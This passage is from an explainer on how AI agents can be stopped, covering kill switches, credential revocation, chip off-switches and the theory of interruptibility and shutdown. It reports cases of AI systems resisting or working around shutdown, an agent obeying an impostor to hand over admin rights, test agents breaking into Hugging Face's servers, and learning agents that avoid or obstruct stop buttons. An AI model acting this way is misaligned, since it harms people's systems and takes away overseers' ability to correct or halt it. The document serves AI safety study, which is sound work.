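A software agent has no motor that a button could disconnect. Suppose the warehouse company has an agent moving 1,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, and an employee sees it putting them in the wrong place. She might first type "stop" into the chat window. This often works, but it is her least reliable way to stop the agent because it depends on the model that is making the mistake.

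### Why a typed "stop" is only a request

An agent consists of a model and a program that runs it. The model only produces text, as Perez explains. When that text contains a request to move a record, the program carries out the request using a credential (a password or digital key) for the database. The program then passes the result back to the model, which produces the next request.

Typing "stop" adds a word to the text that the model will read next. If the program is running a long command, the model may not read the message until the command finishes. The model then usually requests no further actions, but nothing forces it to stop. It may take the message to mean "stop using that folder". In experiments, some models have also worked around an order to shut down.

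Once the operating system ends the program's process, nothing will carry out the model's output, whatever it is. Revoking the agent's credentials or cutting its network access also works regardless of what the model produces. A stop key that interrupts the program is more dependable than a typed message, although a frozen program may not respond to the key.

A stop that works through conversation can also be too easy to trigger. Perez describes a case in which a stranger took the display name of an agent's owner. The agent followed his orders to erase its files, hand over its administrator rights and shut down. A control outside the conversation can check who is logged in.

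TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* recommends keeping the switch in a control system separate from both the model and the agent's program, so that the agent cannot disable it. This works only if the agent's account has no access to that system. An agent with administrator permissions may be able to change the switch.

### Where people can stop an agent

The table adapts Perez's list of places to stop an agent, adding the conversation and the network.

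| Stop site | Who controls it | What a stop halts | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The user | Further actions, if the model complies | Everything, if it does not |
| Agent program | The user, or the company that deploys the agent | New actions by that program | Commands already sent, scheduled tasks, other programs it started |
| Tools and accounts | The deploying company, or the service that issued the account | New requests that use the revoked credential | The program, the model, and requests that use other credentials |
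| Hosting service | A cloud company for the program, the model's provider for the model | The program, or the model's new output | The other half of the agent, and commands already sent |
| Network | The deploying company, data centers, network operators | Traffic on the blocked connection | Work on local machines, and traffic by other routes |
| Chips and power | Data centers and utilities, and perhaps one day chip makers or regulators | All computing on the affected hardware | Copies on other hardware |

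None of these stops undoes what the agent has already done to other systems. Emails stay sent, payments stay made and records stay changed.

Ending the agent's program is fast and precise, but many servers automatically restart programs that exit so that they recover from crashes. The operator therefore has to turn off the automatic restart too. The agent may also have started other programs or helper agents, which keep running unless the operator ends the whole group.

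Revoking a credential stops requests from any program that uses it, including a restarted one. The agent may then try a different tool or route. Some digital keys stay valid until they expire, which can delay the stop by minutes or hours. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, warns that an agent may hold credentials that no human knows about. A company can reduce these problems by giving each agent its own account with short-lived keys. It can then cut off the agent with one revocation, without locking out staff.

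The program and the model often run on different firms' servers. If the model's provider stops answering the agent's requests, the program receives no new instructions but may still finish the commands it has. If the cloud company shuts down the program's server, the model remains available to its other users. The provider could also stop a faulty agent by withdrawing the model entirely, but this would interrupt service for all the model's other users.

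Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that cutting a single machine off from the network is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. He considers a global cutoff almost impossible. One reason, according to Colgan and colleagues, is that blocking every network path to a system means reaching many private companies, and a single missed path can leave it connected.

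Cutting the power is the bluntest option, and it may not work. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. They also conclude that US officials could not lawfully order such a cut quickly. Perez adds that a power cut may corrupt the logs that investigators would need.

### Off-switches in chips

Some researchers want to build the stop into the processors that run AI models. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each of which needs a valid cryptographic license before the chip will work. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks to keep an unlicensed chip running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill-switches among the controls that authorities could apply at data centers.

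Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research center at Berkeley, describes a simpler version to Hall. Each chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. A radio stop uses the same heartbeat and watchdog, but with a much shorter countdown. An agent making 20 changes a second could make 1,200 in one minute, so a chip off-switch could end a long-running incident but would act too late to protect the customer records.

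Chips without the feature would keep working, so the switch would do little until companies had replaced much of today's hardware. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, covering an earlier proposal, points out that hackers would want to control such a switch and that repressive governments could use it against projects they dislike. A false stop could also interrupt every legitimate service on the same chips. Perez found no law in force that covers stopping AI at the chip level. Export controls govern who may acquire the chips, not how their owners run them.

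### Slowing, pausing, isolating, terminating and rolling back

Operators can do several things short of ending an agent outright:

- **Throttling** limits how many actions the agent can take in a given time.
- **Pausing** suspends the agent but keeps its place in the task, so that it can resume.
- **Isolating** cuts the agent off from certain tools, data or networks while its program may keep running.
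- **Terminating** ends the program, and the agent has to start again from whatever it saved.
- **Rolling back** restores what the agent changed to an earlier state.

IBM's AGENTSAFE framework arranges such responses in a "containment ladder", from limits on how often the agent can use its tools to a permanent shutdown. The milder steps make it easier to act on a suspicion. If the employee is unsure whether the records are going to the wrong place, she can throttle the agent while she checks, and a false alarm will waste only a little time.

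The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists ten principles for managing agents. One is interruptibility, its term for people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent. According to the Consensus, developers should build the controls outside the agent's reasoning and let people redirect a task without abandoning it. The companies that deploy agents should decide how serious a problem must be before someone intervenes. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for reversing the agent's effects there when necessary.

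This division of labor makes sense because the company that built the model usually cannot restore a customer's database. "Reverse" is the hardest part, since nobody can unsend an email. The Singapore Consensus also notes that its recommended controls address agents that malfunction, are compromised, or are misused. They don't address an agent that works as its engineers intended but pursues the wrong goals effectively.

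Automatic monitoring can help trigger the milder steps early. In a study that Perez cites, a monitor flagged about 95 percent of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If each record counts as a step, the agent in the example takes 3.7 steps in less than 0.2 seconds, which is enough time for an automatic pause but not for a person to react. An agent that takes one step every ten seconds would give a person 37 seconds.

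### Stopping two seconds late

At 20 a second, moving all 1,000 records takes 50 seconds. Suppose the agent starts using the wrong destination after record 200. The employee gives the stop command five seconds later, at record 300, but the agent takes another two seconds to stop. By then it has moved 340 records, 140 of them to the wrong destination.

The late stop accounts for 40 of the 140:

actions after the command = rate × delay = 20 per second × 2 seconds = 40

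The agent made the other 100 errors before she noticed. If she had throttled it to two records a second as soon as she gave the command, it would have moved four more records instead of 40, but the first 100 errors would remain.

A staged commit can prevent both groups of errors from becoming final. The agent writes each move to a holding area, and a separate program makes it final after a fixed wait. With a wait of ten seconds, every record from 141 onward is still in the holding area when the stop takes effect. The company can discard those 200 moves, which include all 140 wrong ones, and redo the 60 that were right. The job takes 60 seconds instead of 50, but the employee has eight seconds from the first error to notice it and give the command.

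This works because of the wait. If the separate program finalized the moves in batches of 50 as soon as each batch was full, a batch would become final every 2.5 seconds. A two-second delay would then have an 80 percent chance of letting one more batch through, which averages 40 records, the same as without batches. The stop must also reach the program that finalizes the moves, or that program will keep approving the contents of the holding area after the agent has stopped.

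Some actions take effect immediately, with no holding area. If each move permanently deletes the original record, the database can enforce a limit of, say, ten deletions a minute. The agent could then have destroyed at most ten originals, instead of 140, in the seven seconds between the first error and the stop. But at that rate the full job would take about 100 minutes. A better approach is to keep all the originals until someone has checked the new database, then delete them in one approved step. Strict limits make more sense for actions that cannot wait for a check at the end, such as urgent payments.

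The company also has to resume the job without doing damage. If the stop comes after the database has moved record 340 but before the program has noted the move, staff won't know whether it still needs doing. They can safely rerun the last few steps without checking which ones went through if each step is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the location of record 340 to the new database" is idempotent, but "add a copy of record 340" is not, because repeating it may create a duplicate. A payment can be made idempotent by giving it a unique number and having the bank ignore any number it has already processed.

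Without a staged commit, the company would have to roll back the 140 wrong moves. Restoring the whole database from that morning's backup would also erase any changes other employees had made since then. With a log of each move, the company could reverse only the agent's changes, but if each move had also emailed the customer, it could not unsend those 140 mistaken emails.

### Knight Capital

Stock traders learned how expensive a slow stop can be well before AI agents existed. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a US brokerage, had new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but had missed the eighth, where old code began sending orders by mistake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight sent more than four million orders into the market in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The company lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million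 a minute.

Knight's staff knew something was wrong but could not find the cause. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. The old code then began running on those servers too, and the problem got worse. Rolling back a program to an earlier version can restart an old fault, so staff should stop the orders first and look for the cause afterwards.

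The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a rule that already required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset financial limits. Since 2018, EU rules have also required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. It cannot cancel completed trades, so if Knight had used one after five minutes, it would still have owned whatever it had bought by then, but it would have avoided another 40 minutes of trading.

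### Stopping an agent that nobody has identified

When an agent causes trouble on someone else's system, the people who notice may not know where it is running. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's technology-policy center CSET, describes several levels at which someone could intervene, from chips and buildings to software and communications. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch and need not be the company that made the AI. Interventions at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

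Proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to have switches of this kind. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that before ordering a stop, officials ask where the incident is coming from, which effective intervention would be least disruptive, who controls it, and how they will verify that it worked. The first question can take days to answer.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew at first that an AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it.

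| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research environment. On-call staff advise that the test does not need to stop. |
| July 11–13 | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion. |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and halts the tests. |
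| July 23 | Staff report that all work involving the main model's family has shut down. |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds one more version from that family and shuts it down. |

The compromise was attributed to OpenAI's agents four days after it was disclosed and a week after it ended. Hugging Face could protect its own servers before then, because a service can block an intruder without knowing who sent it. But only OpenAI could end the tests and shut down the models, and it did not know until July 20 that its agents were involved.

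After the June alert, the intervention chain failed at a different step. OpenAI's staff noticed the activity and could have stopped the test, but decided not to. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Stopping that test might not have prevented the intrusion two weeks later, since other tests could have gone ahead.

Finding and shutting down the last known version of the model took nine days from attribution, even though all the known versions belonged to one company. To stop a model quickly, a developer needs an up-to-date list of every place it is running.

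### Copies that the developer cannot reach

A developer cannot stop every copy of a model once other people have its weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can stop answering requests. If it publishes them for download, users can run copies on their own hardware, which the developer cannot shut down. Removing the download page prevents some new copies but leaves existing ones running. The Singapore Consensus estimates that models with downloadable weights are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, so this limitation also applies to capable systems.

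A developer may also be unable to stop an agent that runs on a closed model. Colgan and colleagues imagine a developer that licenses its weights to a mid-sized firm, which modifies the model and runs it as an agent in a rented data center. The license limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no technical control over the agent. If the firm doesn't stop the agent, the data center's operator is the next party that can.

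Finding every copy of an agent is difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues note that the sites able to run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than those able to train it. If an agent can set itself up on new machines faster than people can find it and order a shutdown, cutting the power at one site is unlikely to stop it.

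The services that an agent tries to use can still reject its requests, as Hugging Face did, without knowing how many copies of the agent exist or where they run. But each service can protect only its own systems, and it has to distinguish the agent's requests from those of ordinary users.

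## Whether a learning system will accept being interrupted

A learning system can make interruption harder in two ways, even when people can stop it from outside its model. If people interrupt it during training, it may learn to avoid the situations where they interrupt it. If it can predict a stop, it may have a reason to prevent that stop, even if nobody has interrupted it before.

The wiki entry *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) treats interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building agents that let their makers correct them. Nate Soares and colleagues set out that aim in 2015. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), they wanted an agent to tolerate being stopped, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes.

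### A robot that learns to stay indoors

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts its policy to earn more reward, a number that its designers attach to good results. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, described a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. An outdoor trip then pays on average:

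0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

This is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though its designers set the rewards to favor outdoor work. A robot could similarly learn to avoid the colleague who presses its stop button, or to disable the button.

Deleting the records of interrupted trips can introduce its own bias, so it is not a reliable fix. If staff stop the robot only when it skids in the rain, the remaining records will show only successful trips, and the robot will overrate driving on wet ground.

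Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, not as an event in its surroundings. Their interruption operator turns any policy π into one that people can interrupt:

INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h)

The left side is the probability that the robot takes action a after the history h. I(h) is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates whether to interrupt the robot at this point, for instance because someone has pressed the button. π_INT is the policy the robot follows while interrupted, such as standing still. θ_t caps the probability that the interruption takes effect at time t, and it rises toward 1 as the robot learns. If someone presses the button when θ_t is 0.9, the robot stands still with probability 0.9 and otherwise follows its own policy.

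A policy is safely interruptible if, for any pattern of interruptions, there is some schedule for θ_t under which the underlying policy becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task:

lim (t → ∞) [V_best(t) − V_π(t)] = 0

V is the expected future reward from the situations that the interrupted robot actually reaches. Under the definition, the robot ends up choosing as if nobody will interrupt it again. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero.

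### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate toward a target made up of the reward r and the discounted value of what comes next:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot actually took next

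Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state s′, even if the robot did something else. Suppose the discount factor γ is 1 and the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0.

| Method | Target after a normal trip | Target after an interrupted trip | Learned value of going out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Go outside |
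| Sarsa | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Sort boxes for 0.6 |
| Repaired Sarsa | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Go outside |

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by changing one term in its update, replacing the action that the interruption forced on the robot with one drawn from the robot's own policy. The table leaves out the robot's occasional exploratory moves, which lower the value slightly and become rarer over time.

Q-learning avoids the bias only if the software records the interruption correctly. If an emergency stop cuts the power while the robot is trying to carry a box, the program may record that carrying a box earned nothing. The value of carrying a box then falls to 0.5 as well, and Q-learning also keeps the robot inside. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, likewise describes Q-learning as safely interruptible when the interruption overrides the agent's action, but not when it holds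 the agent in place. A robot with an ordinary red button therefore needs a way to signal to its learning software that a person has replaced the action it chose.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof for Q-learning applies to a world with a finite number of states, where the robot can get from any state to any other. The robot must also try every action in every state infinitely often while gradually settling on the actions it rates best. A robot that has crushed someone's hand cannot return to the state before the accident, so the proof does not cover the irreversible harm that emergency stops are meant to prevent.

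The cap θ_t is needed because the robot has to explore. If staff always stopped it at the door when it rained, it would never learn what outdoor work in the rain is worth. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) notes that the method works only if this parameter changes slowly enough. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow is θ_t = 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c at 1, the robot would ignore about one stop command in 14 after a million steps. A smaller c means fewer ignored commands but slower exploration. A second schedule counts visits to each state. With c at 1, the robot would ignore one command in 100 after 10,000 visits to a state.

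An emergency stop must never be designed to ignore a command. In a hazardous place, engineers would have to set the cap on the probability of obeying to 1 from the start and give up the guarantee for any situation that the stop always interrupts. The robot could practice those situations in a simulator, where ignoring a command is harmless.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker version for an idealized agent that no computer could run. The proof covers any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, including those where the agent can make irreversible mistakes. They leave open how to handle interruptions that the robot knows about in advance. If staff switch the robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should put its pallet down beforehand, but a robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to do so.

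### Robots that learn from each other's interruptions

Suppose one warehouse robot often follows another down an aisle where staff keep stopping the one in front. The second robot loses time and may learn to avoid the aisle. Correcting its own record of interruptions would not help, because nobody has ever stopped it.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition of safe interruptibility to groups of robots that learn together. The robots must still be able to explore enough despite interruptions, and the way each robot updates its estimates must not depend on how often people interrupt. Robots that observe one another's actions can meet this condition with suitable learning rules. Robots that treat the others as part of their surroundings also need to know when someone has interrupted another robot, so they can discard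 the affected steps.

### The off-switch game

A robot that has the goal of delivering pallets and the ability to plan can work out that it will deliver none once it is switched off, even if nobody has ever interrupted it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot can reach this conclusion without a survival instinct.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot's goal is to do what the human wants, but it is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, bypassing the switch; propose the plan and wait, so that the human can switch it off; or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

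Suppose the robot believes that its plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human judges perfectly, she allows the good plans and vetoes the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong decision at a rate e, waiting is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

| Human error rate | Act at once | Propose and wait | Better for the robot |
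|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 6 | Wait |
| 10% | 2 | 5 | Wait |
| 30% | 2 | 3 | Wait |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | Act |

The 40 percent threshold equals the probability that the plan is bad. Whenever good and bad plans have equal stakes, the robot does better by waiting only if the human errs less often than the robot's plans turn out badly. A robot that is 99 percent sure of its plan would wait only for someone who errs less than 1 percent of the time. More capable robots may therefore have less reason to defer. Sometimes this is reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

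The single error rate combines missed dangers with needless vetoes, and the rates of the two can differ widely. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If the human in the game vetoed bad plans at that rate and never vetoed good ones, waiting would be worth 2.54, still more than acting. If she also vetoed 10 percent of the good plans, waiting would be worth 1.94, and the robot would do slightly better by bypassing her.

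Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide, and that it strictly gains if it thinks its plan could turn out well or badly. If the robot is certain of the plan's value, it learns nothing from the human's decision and defers only if the human never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

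A designer can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because an overly uncertain robot keeps asking about plans it should carry out, and the loss grows with the number of options it has. In the model, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about her wishes. If the robot could learn her wishes another way, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

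The results are weakest when the human and the robot know different things. Suppose the robot's scanner shows an empty aisle, but the colleague knows a technician is working behind a rack. If the colleague stops the robot, it may treat her decision as a mistake. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, acknowledge that such differences in belief undermine both the original guarantees and their own.

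The same paper shows how training data can make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers, without letting them say that neither is better. If one answer is kinder and the other more accurate, a person may choose differently on different days. A robot that learns from these choices and doesn't allow for uncertainty about what people want will treat the reversals as errors and have a reason to avoid supervision.

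### Compensating the robot for being stopped

Soares and colleagues took a different approach, called utility indifference. They add a correction to the agent's utility function, the scale on which it ranks outcomes, so that it expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the button. Suppose the warehouse robot expects 10 points if it keeps working and 0 if someone stops it. The correction adds 10 points to being stopped, so the robot gains nothing by blocking the button. If it later expects 12 points from working, the correction rises to 12.

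Under utility indifference, a robot loses nothing when someone presses its stop button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. If its shortest route runs over the button's cable, it would damage the cable to save two seconds. This fails Soares and colleagues' own condition that an agent should tend to repair its safety measures. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that such a robot is at best indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. It also learns nothing from the human's decision to press the button, which it treats like an accidental power cut.

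### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved three theorems about why it is hard to build an agent that is both useful and easy to shut down. Under the first, an agent that prefers what it expects with its shutdown button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. For example, a robot that values finishing its work at 10 points and being stopped at 0 would try to keep the button from being pressed. An agent with the opposite preference will try to get the button pressed.

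| Choice | Chance that the button gets pressed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 30% | 7.0 |
| Obstruct it | 5% | 9.5 |
| Press it | 90% | 1.0 |

The robot obstructs the button. If being stopped were worth 12 points, pressing it would be best.

The second theorem shows that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Suppose a robot can rank any two outcomes and is exactly indifferent between shutting down and delivering ten pallets. If it prefers eleven pallets to ten, it must also prefer eleven pallets to shutting down. The third theorem shows that a patient agent, one that cares enough about the future, will accept a loss now to influence whether the button is pressed later. The robot in the table would give up up to 2.5 points to obstruct the button. Perez notes that this creates a trade-off, because discrimination and patience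 also make an agent useful.

Thorstad sets out six assumptions behind the first theorem. Most are standard in decision theory, such as transitive preferences. The most disputed is that the agent cares only about what follows from its choice, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad argues that an agent with any respect for people's wishes would violate this assumption once someone had asked it to stop. The request would also be evidence that carrying on is dangerous. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk but drops it when told to.

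Thornley argues that it would be hard to train a dependable aversion to tampering with the button. Thorstad's reply is strongest for the cases that concern him, where people urgently warn an agent that it is about to cause a global catastrophe. An order to stop because a pallet is crooked is much weaker evidence that continuing is dangerous, so his argument is less reassuring about everyday stops.

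Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar reached a similar conclusion in 2023. They assume that training settles what an agent values in familiar situations but not in new ones, and that every set of values consistent with the training is equally likely. If a patient agent with one such set would choose to shut down in a new situation, swapping the value of shutdown with that of another state, one the agent can keep returning to, gives an equally likely set under which it would not. With nine such states, the chance that the agent chooses shutdown is at most one in ten.

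The argument holds only if training has no influence on behavior in new situations. Thorstad objects that modern systems carry over what they have learned. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

Thornley's proposed remedy drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent has preferences only between outcomes that last equally long. If its shift ends at 2 p.m., it would rather deliver eleven pallets than ten. But it has no preference between any shift ending at 2 p.m. and any shift ending at 5 p.m., so it has no reason to resist an early stop.

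In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds, simple simulated rooms where an agent collects coins and can press a button that changes how long the game lasts. The training reward encouraged agents to collect as many coins as they could in the time available and to choose at random between longer and shorter games. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both counts.

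This neutrality can make the agent much less productive, as Thorstad points out. Suppose a robot can deliver 10 pallets in a short shift, or 100 if it takes a simple step to extend the shift. An ordinary robot always extends the shift and delivers 100, while a neutral one extends it half the time and averages 55. The gap has no upper limit, because the longer shift could be worth any amount. The loss arises only when the robot can influence how long it runs, but even ordinary maintenance can affect that. If designers counted a flat battery as the end of a run, a neutral robot would have no reason to recharge. They would need to train the robot to be neutral about stop commands but still keep itself in working order.

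### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Rewarding the robot for obeying would be simpler, but Benavoli and colleagues show that no fixed reward is large enough. Suppose obeying a stop command earns a bonus of 100 points and each finished task earns 10. A robot that could finish eleven tasks by ignoring the command would earn 110 points, so it would carry on. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus would outweigh any number of tasks, but in this model the robot also earns the bonus for staying on when nobody has told it to stop. Its total would then be infinite whether its work earned 5 points or 10, so it could not tell good work from bad.

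Their solution is a lexicographic ordering, which compares outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. The robot first compares whether each option follows the human's current command, and considers the value of the tasks only if the options are equal on that point:

obey the stop: (1, 0)

ignore it and finish eleven tasks: (0, 110)

The first option wins because 1 is greater than 0, however large the second number is. When nobody has given a stop command, staying on takes priority in the same way, so the robot doesn't shut itself down to avoid work. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building this ordering into the robot and having it learn only the value of the tasks from people. If the training data did not show whether a person had given a stop command, the robot would learn to prefer whichever was more common, running or stopping.

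Strict priorities can go wrong when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else and refuses to drive because any trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They argue that "shut down when told" is clearer and easier to follow. But a robot that gave it absolute priority might still refuse to leave the charging station if radio reception were even slightly better there, since any increase in the chance of receiving a command would outweigh all its work. The designer would have to apply the priority only to commands that have arrived and let the watchdog handle delivery.

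The command also has to lead to a safe state. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the surrounding infrastructure can ensure this, as a qualified pilot does when an airplane's autopilot switches off. For a humanoid, the command would have to start an approved exit, such as a controlled descent. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to implement the ordering in a real system.

### What applies to language-model agents

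Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) report in *ShutdownMod* that tests have found some current models interfere with their own shutdown or keep working after being asked to stop. Researchers dispute whether such results point to a general tendency to resist being stopped or mostly reflect unclear instructions and artificial scenarios.

The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible does not cover language-model agents, which developers usually train with policy-gradient methods. These methods directly make well-rewarded behavior more likely and keep no table of values for a finite set of states. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists both policy-gradient methods and Sarsa as not safely interruptible without modification. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether policy-gradient methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

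Their warning about biased learning does apply. If trainers score every interrupted attempt as a failure, an agent that asks for permission may score lower than one that never asks, because asking gives people more chances to stop it. It would then learn not to ask, much as the warehouse robot learned to stay inside. This can happen only while the model is learning. Most deployed models do not change permanently during use, so a user's stop has no lasting effect unless the developer later trains on the session. The stop may still influence the model for the rest of the session, because it remains in the text the model reads.

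Utility indifference and absolute priority are harder to apply to a language model, which has no explicit utility function for an engineer to edit. The closest equivalent is training the model to rank the developer's standing instructions above a user's requests. Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving such instructions strict priority, but a model that learns this ranking from examples will only tend to follow it.

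The off-switch game offers useful design advice even though language models do not calculate its payoffs. An agent should ask when it is unsure what the user wants, and the person it asks needs enough information to make a good decision. Thornley's theorems describe agents with consistent preferences over long periods, which today's models may not have. The theorems become more relevant as developers train agents to pursue goals over days or weeks. Thornley's remedy has come closest to direct use, since Cullen and colleagues applied a training method based on it to language models as well as gridworld agents.

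A stop mechanism outside the model doesn't depend on any of these methods, but it is more reliable if the agent has no reason to evade it.

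## Who may order a stop, and when operation may resume

A machine that obeys every stop command protects people only if someone has the authority to give one. In a warehouse, anyone near a robot may press its red stop button. An AI model can serve millions of people through other companies' products, and the law often doesn't specify who can order it to stop or who decides when it may restart.

### Four questions about a stop

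Perez divides the problem into four questions: what people can stop (technical affordances), who may stop it (interruption authority), what evidence justifies the stop (epistemic triggers), and whose knowledge counts (epistemic standing).

| Question | Warehouse robot | AI model sold as an online service |
|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The machines in the button's span of control | An account, a capability or the whole service |
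| Who may stop it? | Anyone nearby | The developer, and sometimes a customer, a cloud company or a government |
| What evidence is enough? | A robot heading for a worker | Disputed: a failed test, a report of misuse or actual harm |
| Whose knowledge counts? | That of anyone who can see the aisle | Mostly the developer's, because it holds the logs |

The people who can order a stop may not be the ones who know it is needed. An official may have the power to stop a model but rely on its developer for the evidence, while an outside researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may have no way to make anyone act on it.

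### What stopped 1,213 harmful AI systems

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents. He then excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff built into the system. The others came from companies, platforms, courts or government agencies.

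In 632 incidents, a stop was possible but absent. The missing element was legal or institutional authority in 506 of them and technology in 126. Authority was mostly missing for harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, where somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear right to use it. For physical harms and agentic systems, the technical means were mostly missing.

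The remedy depends on the harm. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 fills a gap in authority by letting a person shown in an intimate image published without consent demand its removal without a court order. The platform has 48 hours to comply. A similar right to demand that a delivery robot stop would achieve little if the robot could not receive the command.

The count of 972 is more reliable than the split between authority and technology. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of incidents, but on whether a stop would have been feasible in only about 60 percent. Some of that agreement is luck, since most incidents fall into the "no stop" category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

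κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Perez reports 0.46 for the stop and 0.32 for feasibility, which implies that chance would have produced agreement of about 63 and 41 percent, respectively. He settled the disagreements with rules fixed beforehand and decided the hard cases himself. The finding about authority could hold despite many mistakes, because more than a third of the 506 cases would have to be wrong in the same direction for technology to equal authority.

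The database contains only publicly reported incidents. If a built-in cutoff works before anyone gets hurt, journalists have little to report, so the 32 technical stops probably understate how often such cutoffs succeed.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about nearly all of these questions. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards. Perez reports that Anthropic limited it to selected organizations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure.

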